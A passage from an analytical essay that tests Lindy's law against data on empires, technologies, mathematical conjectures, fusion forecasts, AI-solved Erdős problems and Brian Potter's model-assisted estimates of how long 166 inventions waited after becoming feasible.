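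Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and also found a constant rate. The mean lifespan was 298 years, which at a constant rate implies a median of 207, and the actual median was 210. The lifespans did not differ significantly from the constant-rate curve in a statistical test, though Ciliberti took the curve's time scale from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

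His figures also allow a rough check of the strict law. Half of the 168 empires, or 84, lasted longer than 210 years. If α is 1, an empire that reaches 210 years has a 21 per cent chance of reaching 1,000, so about 18 of the 84 should have done so. With a constant hazard rate, about six would have. The third, fourth and fifth longest-lived empires in the database all lasted just over a millennium, so the actual number is much closer to the constant-rate prediction.

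Mandelbrot's version, with α = 2, does better here, since it predicts about four. But it predicts that only a quarter of the 84 empires would reach 420 years, whereas the constant-rate curve, which follows the data closely at those ages, predicts about half. The constant-rate curve fits poorly only for the two oldest cases, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India. Each lasted about 2,000 years, and the curve predicts 0.2 empires of that age.

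*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) is worse for Lindy's law, because it found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. A state 150 years old was more likely to end in any given year than one 50 years old. The sample was 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). That article contrasts the levelling-off with human mortality, which doubles every six or seven years. An account on the website Resilience reports a similar pattern in a second database of 291 polities. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, but a survival curve alone can't identify the cause.

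The studies of empires and of states disagree about the first two centuries, perhaps because they count different things. After that, both find a hazard rate that is roughly flat rather than falling.

Ciliberti compares empires with biological species, citing a 1973 paper in which the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that, within a group of related organisms, a species' risk of extinction doesn't depend on how long it has existed. His explanation is known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A species may adapt for millions of years without becoming any safer, because its competitors and predators are adapting too. A long-established product whose rivals keep improving could be in the same position.

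The hazard rate for individual organisms sometimes falls with age. Ord's examples include many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses, which produce large numbers of offspring and give them little protection. Most of the offspring die young, and the survivors can expect more remaining life than a newborn, at least until they reach old age. Frogs are clearly perishable, so Taleb's distinction between perishable and non-perishable things again fails to predict where the law holds.

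### Old technologies that stayed in use

Lifespans of firms, states and species are only indirect evidence about technologies, which can outlast the firms that make them and the states where they are used. Measuring the lifespans of technologies directly would need a list of those introduced in some period, including the failures, with the dates each came into and went out of use.

Histories of technology are a poor source for such a list. In *Invention*, a chapter of his book *The Shock of the Old*, David Edgerton complains that historians have covered only some of the inventions that later succeeded. The inventions they left out were far more numerous. Edgerton says that most inventions are forgotten and often lost, and that owners have kept 10 per cent of patents or fewer in force for the full term. People can go on using an invention after its patent lapses, but the figure does suggest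 that most inventions lose their commercial value early.

Technologies that survive can be very hard to get rid of. Moldova lost 60 per cent of its output after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and by 2001 its people were again using spinning wheels, weaving looms, butter churns and stone bread ovens, which had almost disappeared since the Second World War. Cuba kept more oxen when it lost its supply of tractors.

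In shipbreaking, an older method displaced a newer one. Taiwan dominated the industry in the 1980s, using specialised docks. By 1995 India, Pakistan and Bangladesh had more than 80 per cent of the world market, and thousands of barefoot workers there took ships apart on beaches with very little equipment. Someone using Lindy's law would have correctly predicted that the older method would prevail, although it did so more because of local demand for scrap steel than because of its age.

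Old technologies also improve. Sailing ships got better after steamships appeared, and a new mantle improved gas lamps after electric light arrived. Edgerton finds no evidence that invention in these industries had ever stopped, though the usual explanation is that a threatened industry starts innovating to survive. Engineers went on improving the steam locomotive for decades after the Second World War, when it was already deeply unfashionable. Such improvement could make a technology sturdier with age, as Taleb supposes, but the steam locomotive shows that it doesn't guarantee survival.

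I think Edgerton's material fits the broad form of Lindy's law fairly well. If most inventions disappear early and a few last for centuries, the hazard rate across all inventions must fall at some point. But the early disappearance of weak inventions would be enough to cause that fall, as with the bad batch of lamps. The cases contain no hazard rates, so we can't tell from them whether a technology in general use for a hundred years is any less likely to disappear than one in general use for forty. They give even less support to the strict law.

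### The bathing machine, year by year

Once a technology has gone out of use, we can at least compare the forecasts with what happened. Bathing machines were roofed wooden carts that people rolled to the edge of the sea so that bathers could change in private. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a blog post, says the earliest evidence of them is an engraving from 1735 and that they were almost entirely out of use by the early 1920s. It takes their lifespan as 185 years, which puts the end in 1920.

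Suppose that each year someone forecast that bathing machines would last for as many more years as they had already lasted. The table gives five of those forecasts, each with a 50 per cent interval of the kind Gott gave for the Berlin Wall.

| Year of forecast | Age | Forecast end | Error | 50% interval for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1745 | 10 | 1755 | 165 years too early | 1748–1775 |
| 1785 | 50 | 1835 | 85 years too early | 1802–1935 |
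| 1828 | 93 | 1921 | 1 year too late | 1859–2107 |
| 1870 | 135 | 2005 | 85 years too late | 1915–2275 |
| 1910 | 175 | 2085 | 165 years too late | 1968–2435 |

Over the whole period, the forecasts are off by about 92 years on average, which is half the machine's lifespan. The errors are largest at the beginning and the end. In 1910, for example, the rule gave one of its longest forecasts when the machine had ten years left.

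The blog post counts a forecast as correct if the predicted total lifespan is within 25 per cent of the true one. By that standard the forecasts were right from 1805 to 1851, about a quarter of the time, and the post concludes that the rule is usually wrong. But the rule would get the same score for any technology. It always predicts a total lifespan of twice the current age, which is within 25 per cent of the truth whenever the age is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the full lifespan. That range is exactly a quarter of any technology's life.

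The post also looks for a better multiplier and finds that predicting a total lifespan of 1.25 times the current age is right 40 per cent of the time, from 1846 until the end of bathing machines. This percentage too would be the same for any lifespan. The rule works late in life because it always predicts that the end is near. In 1750 it would have predicted less than four more years for bathing machines, which actually lasted another 170.

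Gott's 95 per cent interval contains the right answer from 1740 to 1915, or 95 per cent of the years, and it would do so for the same share of any lifespan. One technology can illustrate how the errors change with age, but it can't count for or against Lindy's law, because we can't tell from a single lifespan how the hazard rate varies.

A useful test would take all the technologies in a list that had reached the age of 50 and count how many reached 100. Under the strict law, the same proportion of those survivors should reach 200. If the hazard rate were constant, a smaller proportion would reach 200, because a technology is less likely to survive another hundred years than another fifty.

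### Births, deaths and lists of survivors

Anyone compiling such a list would have to decide what counts as one technology. Historians of empires have the same difficulty with better-documented cases. Ciliberti says his database treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one and each Chinese dynasty as separate, but he counts Rome and Byzantium separately when he names the five longest-lived empires. He argues that such choices have little effect on his overall curve, but they greatly affect a forecast about a single case, because a 50-year-old dynasty may belong to a 2,000-year-old empire.

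If a changing hut without wheels counts as the same technology as a bathing machine, the technology outlived the 1920s, and the 1910 forecast may yet turn out too low. The start date is also uncertain, because an engraving of 1735 shows only that the machine existed by then. If it was actually 20 years older, every forecast in the table should have given an end date 20 years later.

Deaths are harder to date than births, because use rarely stops everywhere at once and sometimes starts again. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, counts a state as ended if it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. Under a similar rule for tools, the spinning wheel might have counted as dead in Moldova well before 2001. When a company stopped reporting sales for several years and then resumed, Daepp's team treated it as the same company and added up its active years.

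A technology can also be absorbed into another, as a company can in a merger. Few people now carry a pocket calculator, but most carry a phone that does the same job. Whether the calculator's lifespan has ended depends on whether we count the device or the function, and the function will nearly always appear to last longer.

Even with consistent rules, a record of lifespans can mislead if it leaves out things that have already ended. In the database that Daepp's team used, very few companies die before 1975, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. This reflects gaps in the early records, not unusually healthy companies. The team therefore repeated its analysis using only the years from 1975 onwards, and the half-life estimates changed by less than two years.

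Lists of famous old things have the same gap, and there is usually no way to correct it. Edgerton notes that at least 15 of the 23 companies that spent most on research and development in 1997 dated from before 1914. This shows, as he intends, that large inventing organisations can live a long time. The list doesn't show how likely a company founded before 1914 was to survive, because it contains none of those that closed. If companies had a half-life of ten years, only about one in 300 would have lasted from 1914 to 1997, but that could still include a few giants if there were enough companies to begin with.

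The restaurant scene in *Antifragile*, with its ancient shoes, silverware and tavernas, is a list of this kind. Suppose people introduced 10,000 tools 500 years ago and each has had a 1 per cent chance of going out of use every year since. About 66 would still be in use today. Readers shown only those 66 would probably conclude that tools become more durable with age. But each would still have a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in the coming year, and its median remaining life would be 69 years rather than 500.

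## Technologies that have not arrived yet: models of the wait

The hazard rate for a tool in use is the chance that people give it up this year, and for a pending technology it is the chance that somebody gets it to work this year. The formulas are the same for both, so a forecaster can replace "forty years in print" with "forty years without a cure" and get the same answer. The accuracy of that answer depends on why technologies arrive when they do.

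### Failure as evidence of difficulty

The argument for applying Lindy's law to a technology that has not arrived assumes that the technology has a constant but unknown chance of arriving each year (its hazard rate). Each year without success makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the expected remaining wait grows.

Suppose some chemists are looking for a cheap way to make a material. They think the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 10 per cent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 per cent chance. In the first year their overall chance of success is 5.5 per cent. After 20 years of failure, the problem is 87 per cent likely to be hard, and the chance of success in the coming year has fallen to 2.2 per cent.

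This reasoning works only if people have been trying. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI systems have recently solved some of them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the solved problems were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website listed them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The age of those problems was therefore a poor guide to their difficulty.

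### When one step has to wait for another

Even when people are trying, the hazard rate can rise during the wait, because many technologies need something else first. Suppose work on a machine can't begin until a new material exists. Developing the material and then the machine takes 20 years on average for each, with a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year while that step is under way.

At the start, the machine has no chance of arriving. Later, its hazard rate is 5 per cent multiplied by the probability that the material already exists. For an observer who knows only that the machine has not arrived after t years, that probability is t/(20 + t), so the hazard rate is

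h(t) = 0.05 × t/(20 + t)

The probability that the material exists rises from one half after 20 years to three quarters after 60 years, and the rate rises from 2.5 to 3.75 per cent a year.

| Years waited so far | Hazard rate per year | Median remaining wait | Lindy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34 years | none |
| 20 | 2.5% | 23 years | 20 years |
| 60 | 3.75% | 18 years | 60 years |

The remaining wait gets shorter as the technology ages, towards a minimum of about 14 years, while the Lindy estimate gets longer. An observer who can check whether the material exists doesn't need to know the technology's age. The median wait is 34 years if the material doesn't exist yet and 14 years if it does.

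This objection depends on knowing that each step takes about 20 years. If both steps instead have the same unknown hazard rate, with every value from zero to some maximum K equally likely, averaging the survival curves gives a tail of about 2/(Kt). This is the Pareto curve with α = 1, so the median remaining wait again equals the age. Ord found something similar for machines that wear out. Lindy's law fails under a rising hazard rate only when the forecaster has a fair idea of how fast such steps usually go.

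### When effort grows

Years are also a crude measure of how hard people have tried. Suppose that Lindy's law applies to effort, so that after any amount of work without success there is an even chance that the same amount again will be enough. If the number of researchers never changes, this is the ordinary rule. If effort grows by 20 per cent a year, however, the cumulative total doubles every

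ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 3.8 years

and the median wait is therefore 3.8 years, whether people have pursued the goal for thirty years or for a hundred. (It is slightly less for a young goal, about 3.3 years for one that is ten years old.) For a goal that has gone unmet for 50 years, the ordinary rule gives an 83 per cent chance of at least ten more years without success. The version based on effort gives 16 per cent.

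The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If effort grows by 2 per cent a year, cumulative effort takes 35 years to double. The result also depends on whether the growth continues. If effort levelled off after decades of 20 per cent growth, the work done so far would equal about 5.5 years at the current level. The median wait would rise to 5.5 years, then lengthen by a year for every year of failure, as under the ordinary rule.

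All this assumes that a year of work counts for as much now as it did at the beginning. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) claim otherwise in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. If they are right, a field whose workforce grows exponentially gets less and less from each additional researcher, and counting calendar years may be less misleading than it looks. By contrast, one expert Gizmodo asked about fusion power expects progress "in proportion to resources and funding". A forecaster who uses the 3.8-year figure needs evidence about both the growth of effort and the returns to it.

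### Goals that nobody will ever reach

Both calculations suggest that Lindy's law overestimates the wait, though it can also underestimate it because some goals are impossible.

Suppose a goal has a 20 per cent chance of being impossible, and otherwise a 5 per cent chance of success each year. At first, success within 20 years is slightly more likely than not. After 28 years of failure, the goal is more likely to be impossible than possible, so the median remaining wait is infinite. After 40 years, the probability that it is impossible is 66 per cent, and the chance of success in the next year is 1.7 per cent. Ord notes that in cases like this the chance of lasting forever increases with age, and treats this as a generalisation of the broad form of Lindy's law. The strict form fails because it always gives an even chance of success within a definite time. Inventors have been designing perpetual-motion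 machines for about 800 years, but physics gives no reason to expect an even chance of success in the next 800 years.

A technology may also be possible and never arrive because too few people would pay for it.

### Crawford's two gates

Crawford (2022) combines these considerations in one model. He applies two tests to an invention, technical possibility and a market, and starts counting the wait only when it passes both. In terms of hazard rates, the chance of arrival is zero while the invention fails either test.

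The technical gate covers scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. In the examples from Roots of Progress, builders could not put up skyscrapers until steel girders were cheap, and bicycle makers needed precision machining for gears and bearings. The market gate explains why a device can exist without having much effect, like the Korean movable-type press that came before Gutenberg's. Crawford also requires an invention to be practical, and he calls devices that fail this test, such as early threshing machines that broke down too often, interesting prototypes. He can therefore start measuring the wait well after the feasibility date.

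Even when both gates are open, the hazard rate is finite, because somebody still has to have the idea, find the time and money, and work through the approaches that fail. How quickly this happens depends on the amount of research, how fast researchers communicate, the size of the market and whether society disapproves, as people still did of labour-saving devices in the 1600s. Crawford is therefore not surprised by waits of many years for recent inventions, several decades for those of the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for earlier ones. He thinks the 50-odd years between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's were normal, as was the decade or more between Fleming's discovery of penicillin in mould and its development into a drug.

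If the model is right, the years before the gates opened are no evidence of how long the wait will be afterwards. People wanted to fly for centuries before they had suitable engines, and their failures were little evidence of how quickly someone would succeed with one. Lindy's law would count all those centuries if it were applied from the date people first wanted to fly.

It is hard to tell whether a gate is open. Crawford was once puzzled that navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s, since the need was obvious and flags are simple. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to read distant flags, which moved the start of the wait much later. This explanation may well be correct, but he found it after the fact. He says he can't immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain. A reader commenting on Roots of Progress objects, fairly it seems,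 that a model that can attribute any delay to social context is not really falsifiable. To forecast a pending technology with this model, someone would have to list the missing prerequisites in advance, and could easily overlook one, as Crawford first overlooked the telescope.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures avoid some of these problems. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. It has a start date, when someone poses it, and usually a clear end date, when someone proves or disproves it. Resolving it doesn't require manufacturing or selling anything.

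AI Impacts, a research project on the timing of advances in AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which ones mathematicians had since resolved. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated their survival curve, counting each unresolved conjecture as having lasted at least to its present age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits closely, which implies a constant hazard rate of about 0.6 per cent a year. Under this model, a conjecture that has been open for 300 years has a median remaining wait of 117 years, the same as a new one, whereas Lindy's law would predict another 300 years.

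The write-up doesn't give the number of conjectures, and it warns that the later part of the curve is based on few of them. It also covers only conjectures that people remember. Old conjectures may be more likely to be famous if they have been solved, which would make the waits look too short, but especially hard problems may also be more famous, which would make the waits look too long.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had already tried this with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. They also settled on a constant hazard rate, of 1 per cent a year. That rate implies a mean wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years, well below the 117-year half-life that Bergal found in a similar source.

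Hisano and Sornette don't regard the constant rate as established, because they tried three other curves and the differences in fit were too small to choose between them. One reason is that the number of new conjectures each year grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with the world's population. At that rate, mathematicians pose about 55 conjectures today for every one they posed 200 years ago. Very long waits are therefore rare in the record, even if many of today's conjectures will stay open for centuries, so a Pareto tail would be hard to see.

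The same growth complicates the argument from effort. Hisano and Sornette use world population as a rough proxy for the number of mathematicians. If the numbers of mathematicians and conjectures both grow at about 2 per cent a year, each conjecture may get no more attention than before, and a constant hazard rate would be unsurprising.

Their paper responds to a forecast that Arbesman and Courtland published in *New Scientist* in 2010. Arbesman and Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Critics objected that the sample left out problems that were still open. A list of conjectures proved since 1960, which Kang and colleagues compiled for a different purpose, would have the same defect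 here. It includes the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years to prove, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78, but by design it leaves out open conjectures.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41 per cent, which looks too high on their own model. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year gives 41 per cent over the whole 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 years, and the same rate gives only 11 per cent for the remaining 12. They say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but that growth would have had to raise the average rate more than fourfold to make up the difference. Lindy's law would have given 23 per cent. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024, which is compatible with all of these figures.

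### Fusion power

Fusion power also has a reasonably clear start date and a long record of forecasts. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to generate electricity by fusing light atoms, the process that heats the sun. People have long joked that a working reactor is always thirty years away.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, gives a more exact version, based on 60 years in the field. He says the promised wait for fusion power always matched the age of the research programmes. It was 10 years when they were 10 years old and 30 years when they were 30, and by 2022 it could be more than 50. He calls this a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time", which is Lindy's law applied to a technology that has not arrived yet, although he doesn't use the name.

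This is one man's recollection of briefings. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) reviewed 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 that mentioned how far off fusion was. Based on fitted trends, researchers' latest estimate of the wait was 17.8 years, compared with 27.8 years a decade earlier, 28.3 years two decades earlier and 19.3 years three decades earlier. The table converts these figures into dates and compares them with Lindy's law, counting from 1955 for illustration.

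| Year of forecast | Years since 1955 | Date researchers expected | Lindy date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 38 | 2012 | 2031 |
| 2003 | 48 | 2031 | 2051 |
| 2013 | 58 | 2041 | 2071 |
| 2023 | 68 | 2041 | 2091 |

Under Lindy's law, the expected date moves back by two years for every year the technology fails to arrive. A forecaster with no other information should therefore report a receding date, so a receding date doesn't prove that the forecasters were foolish. The researchers' date moved back by 19 years between 1993 and 2003, close to the 20 years the rule predicts, but it didn't move back between 2013 and 2023.

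That is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. Takeda and colleagues counted any text that quoted the joke as a forecast, reasoning that authors choose what to quote. They counted a 2011 book as a 50-year forecast, although it set out to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. When they fitted straight lines to the forecasts, the downward trends were not statistically significant, though the curves that produce the recent improvement did fit significantly better. Takeda also works for a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo.

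Turchi gives a counterexample to his own pattern. Engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, but hundreds of spacecraft now use electric thrusters. He thinks this happened because engineers could build and test the thrusters quickly and often, which gave progress its own time scale. Fusion machines may be too large and expensive for that, though he sees some hope in start-ups with smaller designs. If he is right, forecasters would learn more from how long each round of testing takes than from the age of the goal.

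The effort going into fusion has grown recently. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting, says that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in private money in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. It also says that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumes, and that experts disagree about whether fusion electricity would make commercial sense. Both gates in Crawford's model may therefore still be shut.

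Company timetables are much shorter than the Lindy estimate. CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has built most of a demonstration machine in Massachusetts and hopes to put power on the grid in the 2030s. Helion, another American company, has been aiming to supply Microsoft by 2028, but *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) says the company has begun to hedge. The chief scientist of ITER, the publicly funded international fusion project, rules out a grid connection in the next five to ten years.

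### A new method for old problems

The Erdős problems give a clearer case of a hazard rate that changed suddenly. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult from 652 open problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, then tested five AI models on them. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

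Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results as of 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The Lean requirement may have kept the scores down. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages as a written argument and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

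By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through a mass release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Erdős died in 1996, so nearly all these problems must have been at least 30 years old. Under Lindy's law, a goal of that age has a less than 1 per cent chance of being achieved in any three months, so the expected number of solutions among the 68 would have been about 0.5. Under the constant rate that Bergal estimated, it would have been about 0.1.

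Bloom's list is not a random sample of conjectures, so we shouldn't expect the pace of those months to apply everywhere. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and claimed full or partial solutions to 372. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs by 10 October. The company has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what the solved ones have in common.

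Still, the jump had little to do with the age of any particular problem. A new method raised the chance of a solution for many problems at once, including some that had resisted mathematicians for decades. Lindy's law treats each wait separately, so it cannot account for this. The 51 conjectures that remain open have now withstood attempts by AI as well as the passage of time. Epoch's extra runs included 172 attempts on problems that Astra never solved, and those failures are probably better evidence of how hard the problems are for current AI systems than another few decades of neglect would have been.

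## Brian Potter's estimates for 166 inventions

To measure how long an invention took to arrive, someone has to estimate when it became buildable, because there is no recorded starting date as there is for a mathematical conjecture. Historians have done this mainly for single inventions, often ones that already seemed late. In May 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, published results for 166 inventions in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, using a language model to supply the dates. A post on the blog (Roughly) Daily, *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom...*, reprints his main results.

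Potter began with the laser. According to Joan Bromberg's history of the laser, the ingredients of its microwave forerunner, the maser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter suspected that such waits were common and wanted to find out how common.

### A list of 190

Potter worked from a list he had already made for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, his 2025 essay on how often several people reach or attempt the same invention. He had taken the list from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to non-incremental inventions whose effect on history was "profound, global, and enduring". He kept those from 1800 to 1970, because earlier inventions are less completely documented and historians may not yet have covered later ones. This left about 190 inventions, and he counted 105 that several people had reached or attempted.

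Potter sorted the inventions into electrical (such as the telephone), chemical (such as mauve dye and the Bessemer steel process), mechanical (such as the steam hammer), electronic (including software), medical (such as the hypodermic needle), and a remainder that includes physical discoveries such as X-rays. He put an engine that needed both new machinery and experiments with fuel into two categories.

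Every invention on the list is a famous success, which probably shortens the waits. Roots of Progress points out that big, obvious opportunities attract many parallel efforts. Minor conveniences attract fewer, and Potter says historians mostly don't write about them, so it is hard to find out whether they took longer.

### The question put to Claude

Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, the same question about each invention. In the question, an imaginary skilled team had a workshop of the period and five years to build the invention. The team could first make one simple precursor (a required part or device that didn't exist yet), but it couldn't use any science unknown at the time.

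Claude had to give two dates. The earliest plausible date is when such a team could have succeeded with some luck. The earliest straightforward date is when several independent teams would probably have converged on a working model. Potter excluded 24 of the 190 items from his results, leaving 166.

The ban on new science pushes some dates later. Radio has to come after Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s, although a Roman metalworker could have made some of the parts. The allowance for a precursor pushes dates earlier. If a machine needs a pump that nobody has made, and the pump needs only ordinary brasswork, the team can make the pump first. If the pump also needs a new alloy, and the alloy needs a hotter furnace, the team has to wait. If the team could make any number of precursors, it could start with a forge and eventually build a turbine, and the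 question would have no useful answer.

The question is also about a team that already knows what it is trying to build, which can make a large difference. *Every physical element of Edison's 1877 tinfoil phonograph was within reach* (Isegoria, 2025), a blog post, quotes ChatGPT's estimate that someone who understood the basic principles could first have made a phonograph around the end of the fifteenth century, almost four centuries before Edison. A lathe drawn in 1483 could carry a stylus slowly along a turning cylinder, and beeswax was soft enough to record the vibrations. One chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but if it is right, the materials were available for most of those four centuries and the idea was missing. A feasibility date doesn't count a missing idea as an obstacle.

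### The aeroplane, the valve and the turbojet

The aeroplane, for example, needed an engine with enough power for its weight. Marginal Revolution reports that such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so the gap is 15 years if we take 1888 as the earliest feasible date.

A team in 1888 would still have needed a lot of luck, because it would have had an engine but very little knowledge of how to shape a wing or keep an aircraft level. The straightforward date requires conditions in which several teams would probably have succeeded, so it has to be later. The history of flight suggests a date around 1900, which would make the stricter gap only a few years. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glider flights before his death in 1896 and published his measurements of lift,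 while motor-car makers were producing lighter petrol engines. Samuel Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time days before the Wrights succeeded. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906.

Someone applying Lindy's law in 1900 would have got 1912 by counting from 1888, or a date after 2300 by counting from Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of flying machines in the 1480s.

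The turbojet, a type of jet engine, had to wait for better compressors and for steels that stay strong at high temperatures, but it needed no new physical theory. Potter contrasts it with the transistor, which depended on the band theory of solids, a product of quantum mechanics. He found that technology was the bottleneck far more often than science, both for the whole list and for inventions after 1900. He adds that the distinction isn't absolute, because anyone who removed enough technological bottlenecks would eventually reach a scientific one.

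The Fleming valve is harder to date. It is a glass bulb containing a hot filament and a metal plate, with most of the air pumped out, and it lets current flow in only one direction. The English engineer John Ambrose Fleming patented it in 1904 as a detector of radio signals. Edison had noticed the one-way current in his light bulbs in the early 1880s, so someone could arguably have built the valve twenty years earlier. But there were no radio signals to detect until the 1890s, so whether the valve was late depends on whether it counts as a one-way conductor or as a radio part.

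### How far to trust the dates

A review of the answers for 20 inventions in Potter's study found that about 97 per cent of the verifiable claims were correct. Potter himself also went through the answers for the Fleming valve, the aeroplane and the turbojet. He says he "wouldn't swear to" the accuracy of the results, but he thinks the answers are probably mostly good enough for tentative conclusions.

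An accuracy of 97 per cent is high, but it still allows errors that matter. If each answer contains 30 verifiable claims, and each claim has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, about three in five answers would contain at least one error. Most errors would be harmless, but an error about the part that delayed the invention could shift the estimated date by decades.

A more serious difficulty is that a feasibility date depends on judging which requirement was met last, and nobody can look that up. For example, an answer might correctly list glass tubes as available in 1600, finely cut screws by 1700 and rubber by 1800, but rubber may not have been the last thing the inventor needed. Perhaps leather would have worked instead, or perhaps the seals also needed a lubricant that the answer omits. A reviewer could mark every factual claim correct even though the date was wrong by a century.

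The estimated gaps could be too short or too long. Histories of invention tend to focus on whatever appeared shortly before the success, so a model trained on them may treat a recent component as essential when an older one would have worked, which would make the gaps too short. Histories also contain little about workshop skill, the quality of materials or the cost of parts, so a model may miss an obstacle and make the gaps too long. Claude had presumably also learned when each invention arrived, which may have pulled its estimates towards that date.

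In another Roots of Progress essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford explains why the second kind of error is hard to exclude. Anyone who says that an invention could have come much earlier has to show that none of its parts, materials or manufacturing processes was an obstacle. Crawford himself had said that the earliest forerunner of the bicycle was made of wood and iron, both ancient materials, until a reader told him that it reportedly used brass ball bearings, which were much newer. Potter's results include the same machine among the inventions that people could have built in antiquity.

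It is easier to show that an invention could *not* have come earlier, and Crawford's model case is the electronic computer. ENIAC, completed in 1945, multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays instead of vacuum tubes. People had strong military reasons to want fast calculation, and several had already built slower machines. ENIAC's speed came from its vacuum tubes, so Crawford is confident that the electronic computer could not have existed before the tube amplifier of 1907. The gap between feasibility and ENIAC is therefore at most 38 years. It is shorter if the computer also had to wait for more reliable tubes, but Crawford is less sure whether it did, even though ENIAC used over 17,000 of them. Even in one of the best-documented cases, the evidence gives the earliest possible date but leaves the actual feasibility date uncertain.

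### How long the gaps are

| Gap between feasibility and invention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less from the plausible date | 107 of 166 | 64% |
| More than 100 years from the plausible date | 30 of 166 | 18% |
| More than 1,000 years from the plausible date | 8 of 166 | 5% |
| 50 years or less from the straightforward date | 150 of 166 | 90% |
| Same, inventions after 1900 only | 60 of 60 | 100% |
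| 10 years or less from the straightforward date, after 1900 only | 45 of 60 | 75% |

More than half of the 166 inventions appeared within ten years of the date when Potter estimates they became straightforward to invent. He concludes that "we mostly don't wait all that long for new inventions".

The gap exceeds 50 years for 59 inventions on the generous date but for only 16 on the strict one. For the other 43, about a quarter of the list, whether the gap exceeds 50 years depends on how much luck we allow the imaginary team.

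The mean gap is also a poor guide to the typical one, as with the theatre producer's five plays, because a few very long gaps raise it. The eight longest total more than 8,000 years, which adds at least 48 years to the mean even when spread over all 166 inventions.

Medical inventions had the longest average wait and electronic ones the shortest. Potter suggests people were reluctant to tinker in medicine, where trial and error could kill the patient. He also thinks some inventions had no use until something else existed. The hypodermic needle, for instance, probably needed a drug worth injecting, such as morphine, which chemists isolated in the early nineteenth century.

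That example shows a weakness in counting from the date an invention became buildable. If nobody had a reason to inject anything in 1700, the lack of a needle then isn't evidence that inventors are slow. Crawford's standard also requires a market, so under it the needle's wait starts much later, as do several of the other longest waits.

Some of the long gaps are for versions that never worked well, such as Loud's 1888 ballpoint. Claude's answer dates Loud's crude pen, which people could have made much earlier, and correctly notes that a useful ballpoint had to wait. Potter's comparison is consistent, because both dates refer to the same crude pen, but it measures the wait for something that hardly anyone wanted. Crawford would call Loud's pen a prototype and leave it out. The difference between a prototype and a practical machine can be large. According to one analysis that Crawford cites,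 Watt's steam engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque as Hero's engine, an ancient steam turbine.

### The gaps and Lindy's law

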